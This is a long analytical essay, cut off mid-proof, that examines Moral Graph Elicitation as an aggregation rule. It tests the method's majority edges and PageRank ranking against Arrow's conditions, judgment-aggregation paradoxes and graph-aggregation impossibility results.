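# Moral graphs as a social choice procedure: Arrow's theorem, cycles, context and comparison with voting rules

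## What a moral graph is and what social choice theory asks of it

A moral graph is a map of human values and of people's judgments about which are wiser. Each value has a card that describes it in a few lines. Arrows, called edges, run from the card for a less wise value to the card for a wiser one, and every edge belongs to a context, such as advising someone in distress. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposed training AI systems on the graph. Their research group, the Meaning Alignment Institute, had sketched the idea in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* in August 2023, and OpenAI funded a first trial that year.

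A chatbot's developer has to decide what counts as a good answer before training can reward it. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they picked. Some developers instead write a constitution, a short list of principles that a language model uses to grade answers. Klingefjord and colleagues call whatever defines a good answer the alignment target. They object that it is hard to tell from raters' comparisons which values shaped them, and that constitutional principles are vague. In one trial, members of the public submitted principles and voted on them, which produced lines such as "The AI should be fun".

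### Values, contexts and the word "wiser"

Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define values narrowly as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with a close friend wants a place that is open and allows some intimacy. Being open is only a means, but intimacy is part of what the person cares about, so it counts as a value. The word "freedom" alone doesn't count because it is too vague to guide a choice. "Abortion is murder" is a slogan, though a value may underlie it.

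A values card is a short description of one value, with a title, a brief summary, and a list of what a person attends to when choosing by that value. The card called Igniting Curiosity lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. This format shows when people use the same word for different values. Klingefjord and colleagues include three cards that could all be called "honesty". One is about matching a claim to the strength of its evidence, another is about phrasing things so that the listener doesn't misread them, and the third is about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself even when that is hard.

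A context is a short text naming a morally relevant aspect of a situation. A scenario is the whole question someone asks the chatbot, and it can contain several contexts. For example, a language model might extract the context "When motivation is an issue" from a scenario about a parent with an unruly child. The context can also change during a conversation.

A person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B in that context. Klingefjord and colleagues give two ways this can happen. A may clarify what really mattered about B, which Taylor calls an epistemic gain. Or A may balance B with other important concerns, for example by showing when honesty should come before tact. The second idea comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who writes of more comprehensive values. The Meaning Alignment Institute used her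 phrase in its August proposal, where an edge was a vote that it is enough to consider one value rather than both.

Judging one value wiser than another is different from preferring it. A doctor may care more about candour than gentleness and still need both at the bedside. Neither value is then wiser than the other on the definition above, however strongly the doctor prefers one.

The parenting scenario from the trial illustrates the difference. A parent writes that their ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework, spends all his time at the computer, and won't behave. The values participants raised included instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. They agreed that someone who moves from discipline to curiosity, where motivation is the issue, has become wiser, which makes the move an upgrade. The reasoning is that both values aim at a sense of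 achievement and curiosity is the more effective way to reach it, so a person who makes the move is likely to feel they have learned what they were after all along. Someone who moves from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment has decided that a different good matters to them, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a shift in focus. Participants saw neither of those two values as better, since there is no obvious third value a parent could use to decide when each applies.

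So a moral graph can leave two values unranked on purpose. The example depends heavily on how one names the good that the two values share. If discipline and curiosity are both about achievement, curiosity may well replace discipline. But a parent who thinks discipline is about keeping one's word even after losing interest could reasonably call the move from discipline to curiosity a shift in focus.

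Klingefjord and colleagues write the whole object as

G = (S, C, U, V, E)

where S is the set of scenarios, C the contexts, U the users who took part, V the values and E the edges. The process that produces it, Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), is then a function from scenarios and users to contexts, values and edges. The last two steps of that process, the forming of edges and the ranking, are where the social choice questions mostly arise, but the earlier ones settle what people get to judge in the first place.

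### From interview to ranking

MGE begins with an interview by a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 in the trial. The participant picks a scenario and says what ChatGPT should consider when it replies. Most people start with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks what they pay attention to when they act on it, what good thing it is meant to protect, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so. It also checks that what they describe matters to them for its own sake. In the trial, 97% of participants got as far as a values card.

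Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full. The participant first says that abortion is murder and that the girl in the scenario should do what Jesus would want. After several questions about a time when the participant feared being pregnant, the chatbot offers a card called Religious Adherence, under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant objects that this would encourage Muslims and Buddhists in a false religion. The chatbot replies that the card is personal and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, and the participant finally accepts it, "but only with fellow Christians". The card in the transcript doesn't include that restriction. The chatbot's reassurance also seems at odds with the purpose of the exercise, which is to find values for a single model shared by everyone.

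The next step is deduplication, because many people describe the same value in different words. Before the participant sees a new card, software searches the existing pool for similar ones by comparing embeddings, which are numerical versions of the text in which similar meanings lie close together. A language model then judges whether two cards would direct a person's attention to exactly the same things. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. When asked afterwards, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well. This step draws up the list of options before anyone compares them, much as a nomination procedure does for an election.

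Participants read a story before they compare two cards. To produce it, a language model groups values that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other, takes a pair, and writes about somebody who moves from one to the other. It first identifies what both values were really about, then what became clear about the first one, and then how each item on the old card changed. The story for discipline and curiosity is a first-person account, with no child in it, by someone worn out by routines. After a chat with a friend about astronomy, the narrator reads for hours and concludes that curiosity drives personal growth in a more enjoyable and lasting way.

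Each participant then reads three such stories and votes on whether the person in each one became wiser. The software picks stories close to the participant's own value. Each vote, called a wisdom judgment, can be yes, no or not sure.

The definition concerns what a person no longer needs after learning to choose by a new value, but participants judge a fictional stranger in a machine-written story designed to make the change look like a gain. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial, acknowledges that the answer is a proxy for the belief that one value is more comprehensive than the other. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the stories can't guarantee that participants mean "wiser" in the intended sense, and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway them. This gap is serious because every later step takes these answers as given.

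When enough participants agree on a move in a context (a majority, on the simplest account), that move becomes an edge in the graph. The final step ranks the values for each context with PageRank, an algorithm published in 1999 for ranking web pages. A value ranks high if other high-ranking values point to it. Klingefjord and colleagues chose PageRank because it lets one person's judgment build on another's. If one participant judges A wiser than B and a second judges D wiser than A, the first judgment also counts somewhat in favour of D. They compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone in the world for the best person they know and following the referrals, instead of asking everyone to vote for a candidate.

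The highest-ranked value is the winning value for its context. To train a model, a developer would identify the context of a conversation, look up the winning value, and have people or another model rate candidate answers by how well they fit its card. The 2024 paper leaves that stage for later work.

### The 2023 trial

For the case study, the researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three scenarios, which the researchers intended to be divisive. In the first, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. The second is the parent's question about the homework. In the third, a user asks ChatGPT to describe the weapons that the January 6 rioters used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the resulting graph had 85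 deduplicated values and 100 edges.

The trial could not have covered every possible pair of values. Eighty-five values make 3,570 pairs, even before separating them by context, and 500 people with three stories each can give at most 1,500 wisdom judgments. Many of those pairs make no sense as upgrades, since they come from different scenarios or concern unrelated goods. But the participants didn't rank the values; each answered three questions about pairs that software had selected, and the graph is built from those answers.

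### Profiles, rules and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' votes, preferences or judgments into a collective result. A profile is the full list of what the individuals submitted, such as everyone's ranking of the candidates. An aggregation rule is a function that turns each profile into one collective result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the standard definition identifies a rule only by which inputs lead to which outputs, so two different sets of instructions count as the same rule if they always give the same results.

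The most familiar rule for several options is majority voting on pairs, which places one option above another if more people rank it higher. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed that this rule can produce a cycle, a chain of judgments that returns to its start, so that each option in it loses to another. In the parent's case, suppose a third of the voters rank discipline first, curiosity second and family environment third. Another third rank curiosity first, family environment second and discipline third, and the remaining third rank family environment first, discipline second and curiosity third. Two thirds then put discipline above curiosity, two thirds put curiosity above family environment, and two thirds put family environment above discipline. The group therefore has no ranking, even though every voter has a sensible one.

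In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule does better. He set out conditions that a reasonable rule ought to meet when it turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every logically possible profile of rankings, however much people disagree.
- Ordering: the collective result is itself a proper ranking. It compares every pair of options, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
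- The Pareto condition: if everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's strict preferences settle the collective ranking whatever everyone else thinks.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least two people and three or more options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pairwise majority voting meets all of them except ordering. It fails ordering because majority preferences can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example.

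Independence is the least obvious of the five conditions, and the Borda count shows what it forbids. Under the Borda count, each voter gives the most points to their top option and one fewer for each place below, and each option's points are summed across voters. In the encyclopedia's example, with fifteen voters and four options, z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter then reorders their ballot but still ranks x above z, and no other ballot changes, yet x now beats z by 52 to 51. The result flips because moving the other two options changes the number of places between x and z on that ballot. The Borda count also bears on AI training through RLHF. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, a 2026 paper, cites a known result that the usual way of fitting a score to raters' comparisons ranks answers, at its optimum, as the Borda count does.

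The proof doesn't require the options to be candidates or policies. According to the encyclopedia, the theorem also applies to conflicting value rankings, among other things, as long as the inputs are rankings and the conditions are plausible for the case. Anyone who accepts that setting has to give up one of the five conditions or use a rule that takes in more information than rankings contain.

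### Why the question arises for moral graphs

A shared model needs a single alignment target, but many people's values should shape it. Some rule has to turn their judgments into one result, even if nobody wrote it down as a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every objective that trains a model on preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

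Klingefjord and colleagues contrast their method with much of this literature. They reject aggregative mechanisms, by which they mean voting for the most popular values, averaging them, or bridging, which favours statements with support across opposed groups over those with the most total votes. They argue that such methods miss how much values depend on context, since a person in a city with no children and a parent of ten in a small town may disagree only because they live differently. They also argue that these methods cut off moral learning, because people's values improve as they come to understand what matters to them, and averaging selects the middle of the range rather than the values that have developed furthest. They also reject markets and bargaining, because both arrange deals among fairly few parties. They group MGE instead with Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack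 Overflow, where a large group works on a shared structure and ultimately approves of it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast with voting, which it describes as treating values as competing preferences.

This is a fair criticism of popularity contests, but MGE still falls within social choice theory. By the encyclopedia's definition, an aggregation rule is anything that maps a profile to a collective result, and MGE maps some 1,500 answers to a graph and the graph to winning values. The August 2023 proposal itself called for an "aggregation function" to select the wisest values from the relevant part of the graph, and warned that this step might involve a trade-off between democratic legitimacy and wisdom.

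It is unclear how far the classical results apply to this rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* calls Arrow-style impossibilities suggestive but not directly decisive for RLHF, partly because a model has a vast space of possible outputs, while an election has a list of candidates. A moral graph resembles an election in having a finite set of options, its cards. It differs in that participants submit scattered judgments about pairs of cards, tied to contexts, and judge which card is wiser rather than which they like better. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that this additional information may overcome some impasses of social choice theory, but leave that claim for later work. Edelman and colleagues still list the formal properties of democratic value aggregation among their open questions.

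Does Arrow's theorem apply to the procedure, and which of his conditions does the procedure meet? If the theorem applies, does the additional information, or the agreement found in the trial, provide a way around it? What should happen when the edges form a cycle, and does PageRank pick winners that the judgments support? Do separate contexts remove conflicts or only move them elsewhere? Would one of the voting rules already used or proposed for AI alignment work better?

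## How individual judgments become edges

Arrow's conditions apply to a rule, so testing MGE against them requires writing down its rule first. For a context c and an ordered pair of values (a, b), some participants judge a story about someone who moves from a to b in that context. The software counts their answers to decide whether to add the edge a → b to the graph. The opposite edge, b → a, is a separate question with its own story and voters.

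A complete rule specifies who answers, which answers they can give, and how many of each answer are needed to create an edge. The published accounts differ on all three.

### Voters, answers and thresholds

In its August 2023 proposal, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to ask each participant whether another value was more comprehensive than the one they had just described. Everyone voting on a → b would then have held a and known from experience what they were giving up. In the trial, the stories only had to be close to the participant's own value, so a voter on a → b might hold a, b, or only a similar value.

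The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial lists four possible answers, while Klingefjord and colleagues list only yes, no and not sure. With four answers, a voter could call the move an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or an unrelated or parallel concern, or could be unsure. One parent may think that moving from curiosity to a healthy family environment just changes the subject, and another may think it is a step backwards. Both would have to answer no if there were only three options, but with four, only the second parent votes against the direction of the edge.

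Klingefjord and colleagues create an edge when a majority of participants agree that one value is wiser than another. They don't specify whether "not sure" counts in the total. If fifteen people read a story and seven say yes, five say no and three aren't sure, the yes answers make up 58% of those with an opinion but only 47% of all answers.

The October report sets a stricter test. The institute discards an edge if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way. It also discards edges whose answers have high entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread. The report leaves the exact cut-offs to the code. If pᵢ is the share of voters who give answer i, the entropy is

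H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 2 when four answers are equally common.

Entropy is an odd test of agreement here because it can be lower for a nearly even split than for a large majority. Suppose twelve of fifteen voters see an increase in wisdom and the other three split evenly among the three remaining answers. The entropy is 1.04. If eight see an increase and seven see a parallel concern, the entropy is only 1.00. Any cut-off that admits the first edge therefore also admits the second, although almost half the voters on the second saw no gain. The test for opposition wouldn't exclude the second edge either, since nobody called the move a decrease. A minimum share of votes for an increase would be simpler and would separate the two cases.

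### One person's judgment or a majority's

Klingefjord and colleagues use the word "edge" in two senses. In their formal definition, an edge records that a user thinks one value is wiser than another in a context. The August proposal likewise treats each edge as one user's vote. But in their illustration of the process, an edge requires a majority, and elsewhere they speak of broad agreement. The edges in the trial's graph are of this second kind, since the October report describes tests that each edge had to pass.

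If an edge is one person's judgment, the graph is a record of the profile. Suppose nine people judge b wiser than a and six judge a wiser than b. The graph then has fifteen arrows between the two cards, nine in one direction and six in the other, and the algorithm that later ranks the values does all the aggregation. Only a yes produces an arrow, so a move that ten people accept and nobody rejects looks the same as one that ten accept and thirty reject.

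If an edge represents a majority's agreement, it is already a collective decision. Eight votes out of fifteen produce the same edge as fifteen out of fifteen, and the graph does not record the seven who disagreed. This makes the graph smaller and easier to read as the group's view. However, tracing a winning value back to individual participants, which Klingefjord and colleagues count as a strength of the method, then requires the votes as well as the graph.

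Their main argument for PageRank, that one person's judgment can build on another's, fits the first kind of edge better. In a majority graph, neither judgment has any effect until enough other people agree with it. A participant with unusual insight can still contribute a card, but others have to accept the arrows that lead to it.

### Aggregating judgments

Klingefjord and colleagues group MGE with Wikipedia and Stack Overflow as a fourth type of social choice mechanism, one that doesn't aggregate. The comparison with Wikipedia is weak. A Wikipedia editor sees the current article, changes it, and may have to defend the change if someone reverts it. MGE participants can't draw arrows themselves or argue over other people's. They contribute a card and answer three questions, and software does the counting. Stack Overflow is a closer match, but partly because its users vote answers up and down,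 which is a form of aggregation.

The comparison also rests on the group's approval of the result. After the trial, each participant saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their card's position was fair. This result is favourable, but participants were surveyed after the graph was finished, so their answers could not affect it.

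Applying a threshold to each edge is still a way of aggregating, but it aggregates judgments instead of preferences. Christian List and Philip Pettit founded the modern field of judgment aggregation with *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), which concerns groups that accept or reject propositions. Because a proposition can be true or false, a judgment can be mistaken, whereas a preference ranks options for the person who holds it. A majority's judgment can therefore count as evidence, which the Condorcet jury theorem makes precise. But when propositions are logically linked, the majority's judgments can be inconsistent even if each individual's are consistent.

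A chain from the trial can illustrate this. According to the October report, participants judged that helping users find mentors or explore different options is wiser than giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints. They judged that helping users think critically about those viewpoints is wiser still. Imagine three participants who answer about each step and also about the whole move from the list to critical thinking:

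| Participant | Exploring is wiser than listing | Critical thinking is wiser than exploring | Critical thinking is wiser than listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

By the definition of "wiser", if exploring makes the list unnecessary and critical thinking makes exploring unnecessary, then critical thinking makes the list unnecessary too. Anyone who accepts the first two judgments should therefore accept the third. All three participants are consistent in this way, but a majority accepts each of the first two judgments and a majority rejects the third.

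List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule accepts any consistent individual judgments, treats all voters alike, and decides every proposition by the same test on the votes for that proposition alone. For propositions with links of this kind, no such rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments. MGE also applies the same test to each edge separately, but it doesn't require a complete set of judgments. An edge that fails is left out of the graph, which is weaker than a collective judgment that the move is no gain. The theorem therefore doesn't prove a fault in MGE, but it does explain why a threshold on single edges can't guarantee that the edges are consistent with one another.

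In practice, the conflict in the table would probably stay hidden. The software doesn't have to ask anyone the third question, and a ranking that follows the arrows would place critical thinking above the list as if the group had agreed to it. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge assuming that judgments carry over along a chain. They believe the trial supports this for at least one step and call for more research.

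### Questions that run in one direction

In an ordinary vote between two options, a vote for one is a vote against the other, so at most one can have a majority. If 60% of people prefer curiosity to discipline, at most 40% can prefer discipline to curiosity. Transition stories don't rule out majorities in both directions, because a story about moving from discipline to curiosity tests one edge and a story about moving the other way tests another.

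Both edges can therefore fail, and they should if the move is only a shift in focus. Both can also pass, in which case each value counts as wiser than the other and the two edges form the shortest possible cycle. This can happen without anyone contradicting themselves, because different people may read the two stories.

Two opposite edges can both pass even if neither move would win a majority when described neutrally. Suppose that after a neutral description 45% of people would accept the move from discipline to curiosity, 35% would accept the reverse, and 20% would call them separate goods. If stories that present each move as a gain add 20 percentage points to its support, the edges pass with 65% and 55%.

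According to the October report, 71 potential edges had enough votes to consider, and the institute eliminated only two, both bidirectional, because voters disagreed about which value was wiser. This low count is more reassuring if more pairs went to participants in both directions. If the model wrote a story only for the direction it rated more plausible, the reverse edge had little chance of winning votes. The four-answer format would help, since participants could call the move a decrease in wisdom without seeing the opposite story. The three-answer format doesn't allow this, because a "no" can also mean that the two values are unrelated.

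A direct check would be to randomly split the people eligible to judge a pair of values, then show one half a story about moving from the first value to the second and the other half a story about the reverse, both written with the same prompts. If the two stories won similar approval, the votes would reflect the writing more than the values. The institute gives a related condition for superintelligent AI, saying moral graphs would work only if the AI can't produce good-sounding moral reasoning for arbitrary transitions. This condition seems just as necessary for GPT-4, which wrote the stories that 500 Americans read in 2023.

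### Who draws up the questions

The trial had 7,140 possible moves between values, counting each pair in both directions, and 71 of them, about 1%, gathered enough votes. Some selection was necessary, but choosing the questions also gives control over the result, just as a committee chair can block a proposal that most members support by never calling a vote on it. In MGE, the prompts, the embeddings and GPT-4 together determine which moves participants vote on, so a value can't gain an edge that was never proposed in a story, however many participants would have approved it.

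The card Religious Adherence, which came from the earlier participant's answers about abortion, belongs to a branch about religion in the finished graph. The winning value in that branch is Faith-anchored personal growth. Under that value, ChatGPT should consider a person's relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as evidence that the process is robust, since a less ideological value won.

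The same participant also told a story that runs roughly the other way. They recalled fearing they were pregnant at college, when they thought mostly of themselves, and said they would have had an abortion. They had since matured in their faith and learned to look to the Bible when unsure. By their own account, this move towards religious adherence was a gain in wisdom. Other participants might have rejected it, but they could only do so if the software wrote it up and showed it to them. A model that rates a move towards religious authority as less plausible than one towards personal growth would be less likely to do that.

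Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that real transitions from users' conversations might one day replace the generated stories. This would help with both the persuasiveness of the stories and the choice of questions, because people's own histories would determine which transitions participants vote on. But it would introduce a different bias, towards the transitions that chatbot users happen to talk about.

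When a graph stores only accepted edges, an absent edge can mean either that participants read the story and rejected it or that the software never wrote the story. A developer should treat these cases differently, since a rejection is a finding about people's values, while an unwritten story is a gap that another round of questions could fill.

### How many votes an edge has

Each person gave only three of a possible 7,140 answers, so the profile is almost entirely blank. Many of the cycles and near-ties in such a graph could come from who happened to be asked.

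The people who vote on an edge are not a random sample, because participants mostly judged moves between values like their own. This is reasonable, since someone who cares about discipline is better placed than someone who doesn't to judge whether curiosity covers what discipline was for. But it also gives each edge a different electorate, with many voters on moves between popular values and few on moves between values that few participants hold. The order of arrival also matters, because the pool of cards starts empty and the software keeps writing stories while people take part. A card from the tenth participant could collect dozens of votes, while the same card from the last participant would have little or no chance to collect any.

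In October 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute described the moral graph as a bridging result that needed no bridging mathematics, because it kept only edges with little disagreement about direction. This filter can ensure support from both parties if the threshold is high and each edge has a balanced set of voters. With equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, an edge with 90% support overall must have at least 80% in each party, whereas an edge with 55% could have 90% in one party and 20% in the other. But the institute also reports that Republicans and Democrats raised slightly different values, and the software sends people to the stories nearest their own. Some edges could therefore have passed with voters mainly from one party.

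The institute searched its data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat supported different values and both judged a third one wiser. It found many, but each case requires only one such pair of people. Support for each edge within each party would be stronger evidence.

Even if voters were chosen at random, each edge would have few votes. The trial collected at most 1,500 votes, which would average 15 for each of the 100 accepted edges. The true average must be lower, since some votes went to moves that failed. The table shows how often an edge with 15 independent yes-or-no votes would pass, depending on the share of the population that would say yes. The second threshold, 12 votes out of 15, just illustrates a stricter rule.

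| True support | Passes with a majority (8 of 15) | Passes with 12 of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 60% | 79% | 9% |
| 70% | 95% | 30% |
| 80% | over 99% | 65% |

A move that 60% of people would reject has about a one in five chance of becoming an edge by majority. The stricter threshold nearly eliminates this error, but it also rejects most of the moves that 70% of people would accept. More votes per edge would reduce both errors. With 51 votes, the chance that a majority wrongly accepts a move with 40% support falls to about 7%, and with 101 votes it falls to about 2%. Collecting 101 votes on each of 100 edges, at three votes per person, would take nearly 3,400 participants, even if nobody voted on a move that failed.

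Fifteen is also only an average. An edge between two rare values could quite possibly have five votes, and at that number a move with 40% support passes by majority almost a third of the time. The institute did set some minimum, since it refers to 71 potential edges with enough votes. Two of these were eliminated, leaving 69, yet Klingefjord and colleagues report 100 edges from the same trial. They also report omitting unresolved conflicts about 4% of the time, while two out of 71 is a little under 3%. Some pairs may appear more than once in the larger graph because they came up in several contexts. Its minimum may also be lower, in which case the additional edges are the ones with the fewest votes.

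Vote counts would settle much of this. The October report refers readers to a repository with the code and an export of the graph, and OpenAI lists the project under its original name, Democratic Fine-Tuning, in its public repository of democratic input projects. An audit could start by counting the answers of each kind behind every edge, broken down by the voters' party, and the moves that participants judged in both directions. Until someone publishes those counts, 15 votes per edge is a generous estimate.

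## Whether Arrow's theorem applies to a moral graph

The edges of a moral graph might not form a ranking of the values, even if hundreds of votes support each edge. Arrow's theorem concerns this problem, but the two stages of MGE, forming edges and ranking values, satisfy different conditions of the theorem.

We can compare the stages using a single context, such as "When motivation is an issue", with at least three values. We assume that every participant judges every move between these values, in both directions, and that an edge needs a simple majority. In the trial, each person judged only three moves, but assuming complete votes separates problems with the rule itself from problems caused by missing data.

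### Arrow's conditions at each stage

| Condition | Edges by majority | Ranking by PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Met | Met |
| Pareto condition | Met | Met if votes are complete and each person's judgments are transitive |
| Independence | Met | Not met |
| Non-dictatorship | Met | Met |
| Transitive result | Not met | Met |
| Complete result | Not met | Met |

MGE easily meets universal domain, because the software can count any set of answers and PageRank can score any graph, including one with cycles. Participants don't have to submit a full ranking, or even consistent judgments, so MGE accepts more kinds of input than Arrow required. This doesn't help it avoid the theorem, because the inputs it accepts still include every case where all participants rank the values completely, and Arrow's proof requires only those cases.

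The majority edges also meet the Pareto condition. If every participant judges curiosity wiser than discipline, the edge from discipline to curiosity gets a majority. It is less obvious whether the final ranking respects this unanimity, because PageRank is computed from the edges, not the votes. The algorithm gives each value the same small base score, and each value passes on a fixed share of its total score, usually 85%, in equal parts along its outgoing edges.

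Suppose everyone judges b wiser than a, and each person's judgments are transitive. Then anyone who judges a wiser than a third value x also judges b wiser than x. If a majority accepts the edge from x to a, the same people accept the edge from x to b. So b receives everything that a receives, plus a share of a's own score, and ranks higher than a.

This argument fails when votes are missing. Suppose three values each have an edge to a, and a has edges to b and c, all unanimous, but participants were never asked about moving directly from those three values to b or c. With a base score of 1, a scores 3.55, while b and c score 2.51 each. So a ranks first, even though everyone who read the story thought b wiser than a. Since only about 1% of the possible moves in the trial gathered enough votes, gaps like this must have been common.

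Independence holds for the edges because each edge depends only on votes about the two values it connects. This remains true under the stricter tests in the October 2023 report, which discard an edge if too many people think it should point the other way, because those answers still concern the same two values. PageRank violates independence because a value's score depends on the scores of the values that point to it. Votes on other pairs can therefore reverse the order of two values even if nobody changes their mind about those two. Klingefjord and colleagues also departed from independence before ranking the values. They found one small cycle in the trial's graph and ignored its edges, so whether each of those edges counted depended on votes about the others.

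No participant is a dictator at either stage, since all votes on an edge count the same. But Arrow's non-dictatorship condition covers only the people in the profile. GPT-4 wrote the stories and helped select the moves that participants voted on. It cast no votes, so its influence isn't dictatorship in Arrow's sense, however large it may have been.

The two stages differ most in whether they always produce a ranking. Majority edges can fail to be transitive, either by forming a cycle or by forming a chain with no direct edge from its first value to its last, as in the earlier example where majorities accepted both steps from a list of viewpoints to critical thinking but rejected the direct move. The edges are also deliberately incomplete, so that participants can leave curiosity and a healthy family environment unranked. PageRank always produces a ranking because it gives each value a numerical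 score.

This completeness can impose an order that participants didn't endorse. If curiosity and a healthy family environment belong to the same context, PageRank will put one above the other unless their scores tie, even though participants thought neither was better. When a graph omits a conflict, Klingefjord and colleagues call the result pluralistic and say it allows for "model discretion". A developer who trains the model on whichever value has the highest score removes that discretion.

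### How the ranking avoids the theorem

Taken as a whole, MGE avoids Arrow's theorem in the same way as the Borda count, by dropping independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all familiar voting methods that let people rank three or more options violate this condition. RLHF, the method MGE is supposed to improve on, also violates it, insofar as it ranks answers as the Borda count does.

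Judgments of wisdom might still let a rule do things that it can't do with preferences. One way to check is to keep the values but remove PageRank. Suppose the three groups in Condorcet's example rank discipline, curiosity and family environment by wisdom instead of preference. Each group's view is still coherent, but the majority edges form a cycle.

PageRank also avoids Arrow's theorem when it ranks options by people's preferences instead of their judgments about which values are wiser. If 500 people compare restaurants, and an arrow runs from one restaurant to another whenever a majority prefers the second, PageRank will produce a complete and transitive ranking with no dictator. The earlier argument about the Pareto condition still applies. Judgments of wisdom avoid the theorem only with PageRank or another method that drops independence.

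Values could still matter indirectly. If people agree more about wisdom than about what they like, profiles such as the circular one above might be rare. But that would be a fact about the participants, and it would need evidence.

There is also a decent argument that independence is the right condition to drop. PageRank combines votes along a chain, so votes for D over A and for A over B help put D above B, even if nobody compared those two. Independence forbids this. That makes some sense when people only report what they like, because one person's taste for A over B is little evidence of how a group should rank D and B. But if judgments of wisdom can be right or wrong and carry over along a chain, those votes are evidence that D is wiser than B, and it would be odd to ignore them.

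This argument justifies using votes on one pair as evidence about another, but not everything PageRank does with them. For example, if value A has an edge to D and gains a second edge to E, it passes half as much score to D, even though learning that E is also wiser than A is no reason to think less of D.

Giving up independence can also leave a procedure open to strategic voting and strategic agenda setting, according to the encyclopedia. Because software selects the three questions each participant answers, strategic voting seems a small risk, but agenda setting is a bigger one. Under PageRank, an additional story about two other values could change whether curiosity ranks above discipline, which independence would rule out. Whoever controls the stories therefore has some control over every comparison in the context.

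### Settling for a partial order

A moral graph doesn't have to rank every value, so a developer could try to keep independence by skipping PageRank, voting on each edge separately, and requiring only that the result be a partial order. A partial order is a transitive set of edges with no cycles, and it can leave some values unranked. Arrow's theorem as usually stated doesn't rule out this approach, because it applies only to procedures that produce a complete ranking.

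Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, proved a more general theorem that does cover it. In their setting, each member of a group submits a directed graph on the same set of points, and a rule combines these into one collective graph. An edge can mean anything: that one option is better than another, that one argument attacks another, or that two data points belong together. They consider rules that meet three conditions:

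- Unanimity: if everyone accepts an edge, it appears in the collective graph.
- Groundedness: if nobody accepts an edge, it doesn't appear.
- Independence of irrelevant edges: whether an edge appears depends only on who accepts that edge.

Majority voting on edges meets all three. Endriss and Grandi then ask which properties such a rule can preserve, so that the collective graph has the property whenever all the individual graphs do. The answer depends on three features that a property may have:

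- A property is contagious if, given certain other edges, accepting one edge forces a person to accept a neighbouring one. Transitivity is contagious because, once b → c is in place, anyone who accepts a → b must also accept a → c.
- A property is implicative if accepting two edges can force a person to accept a third. Transitivity has this feature too.
- A property is disjunctive if it can require at least one of two edges. Completeness is disjunctive, since it requires an edge between any two points in one direction or the other.

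The theorem applies when there are at least three points. If a rule meets the three conditions and preserves a property that is contagious and implicative, it must be an oligarchy, meaning that an edge appears exactly when every member of a fixed group of people accepts it. If the property is also disjunctive, the group has only one member and the rule is a dictatorship.

| What the collective graph must be | Contagious | Implicative | Disjunctive | Rules that remain |
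|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | Yes | Yes | No | Oligarchies |
| Transitive and complete | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dictatorships |
| Transitive, with at least one edge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dictatorships |
| Free of cycles | No | No | No | The theorem doesn't apply |

Arrow's theorem follows from the second row. The first row covers partial orders, so a developer who gives up completeness must still accept oligarchs, though not necessarily a dictator.

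### Why oligarchs appear

The proof is based on which groups of people can get an edge into the graph. A group is a winning coalition for an edge if the edge appears when exactly those people accept it. Because of independence, a list of the winning coalitions for each edge describes the whole rule.

The first step shows that every edge has the same list of winning coalitions. Suppose a coalition wins for a → b, everyone accepts b → c, and exactly the coalition's members accept a → b and a → c. The collective graph then contains b → c, by unanimity, and a → b, because the coalition wins there. To be transitive, it must also contain a → c. Since only the coalition's members accept a → c, the coalition wins for that edge too. Repeating the argument from edge to edge shows that the coalition wins for every edge in the graph.

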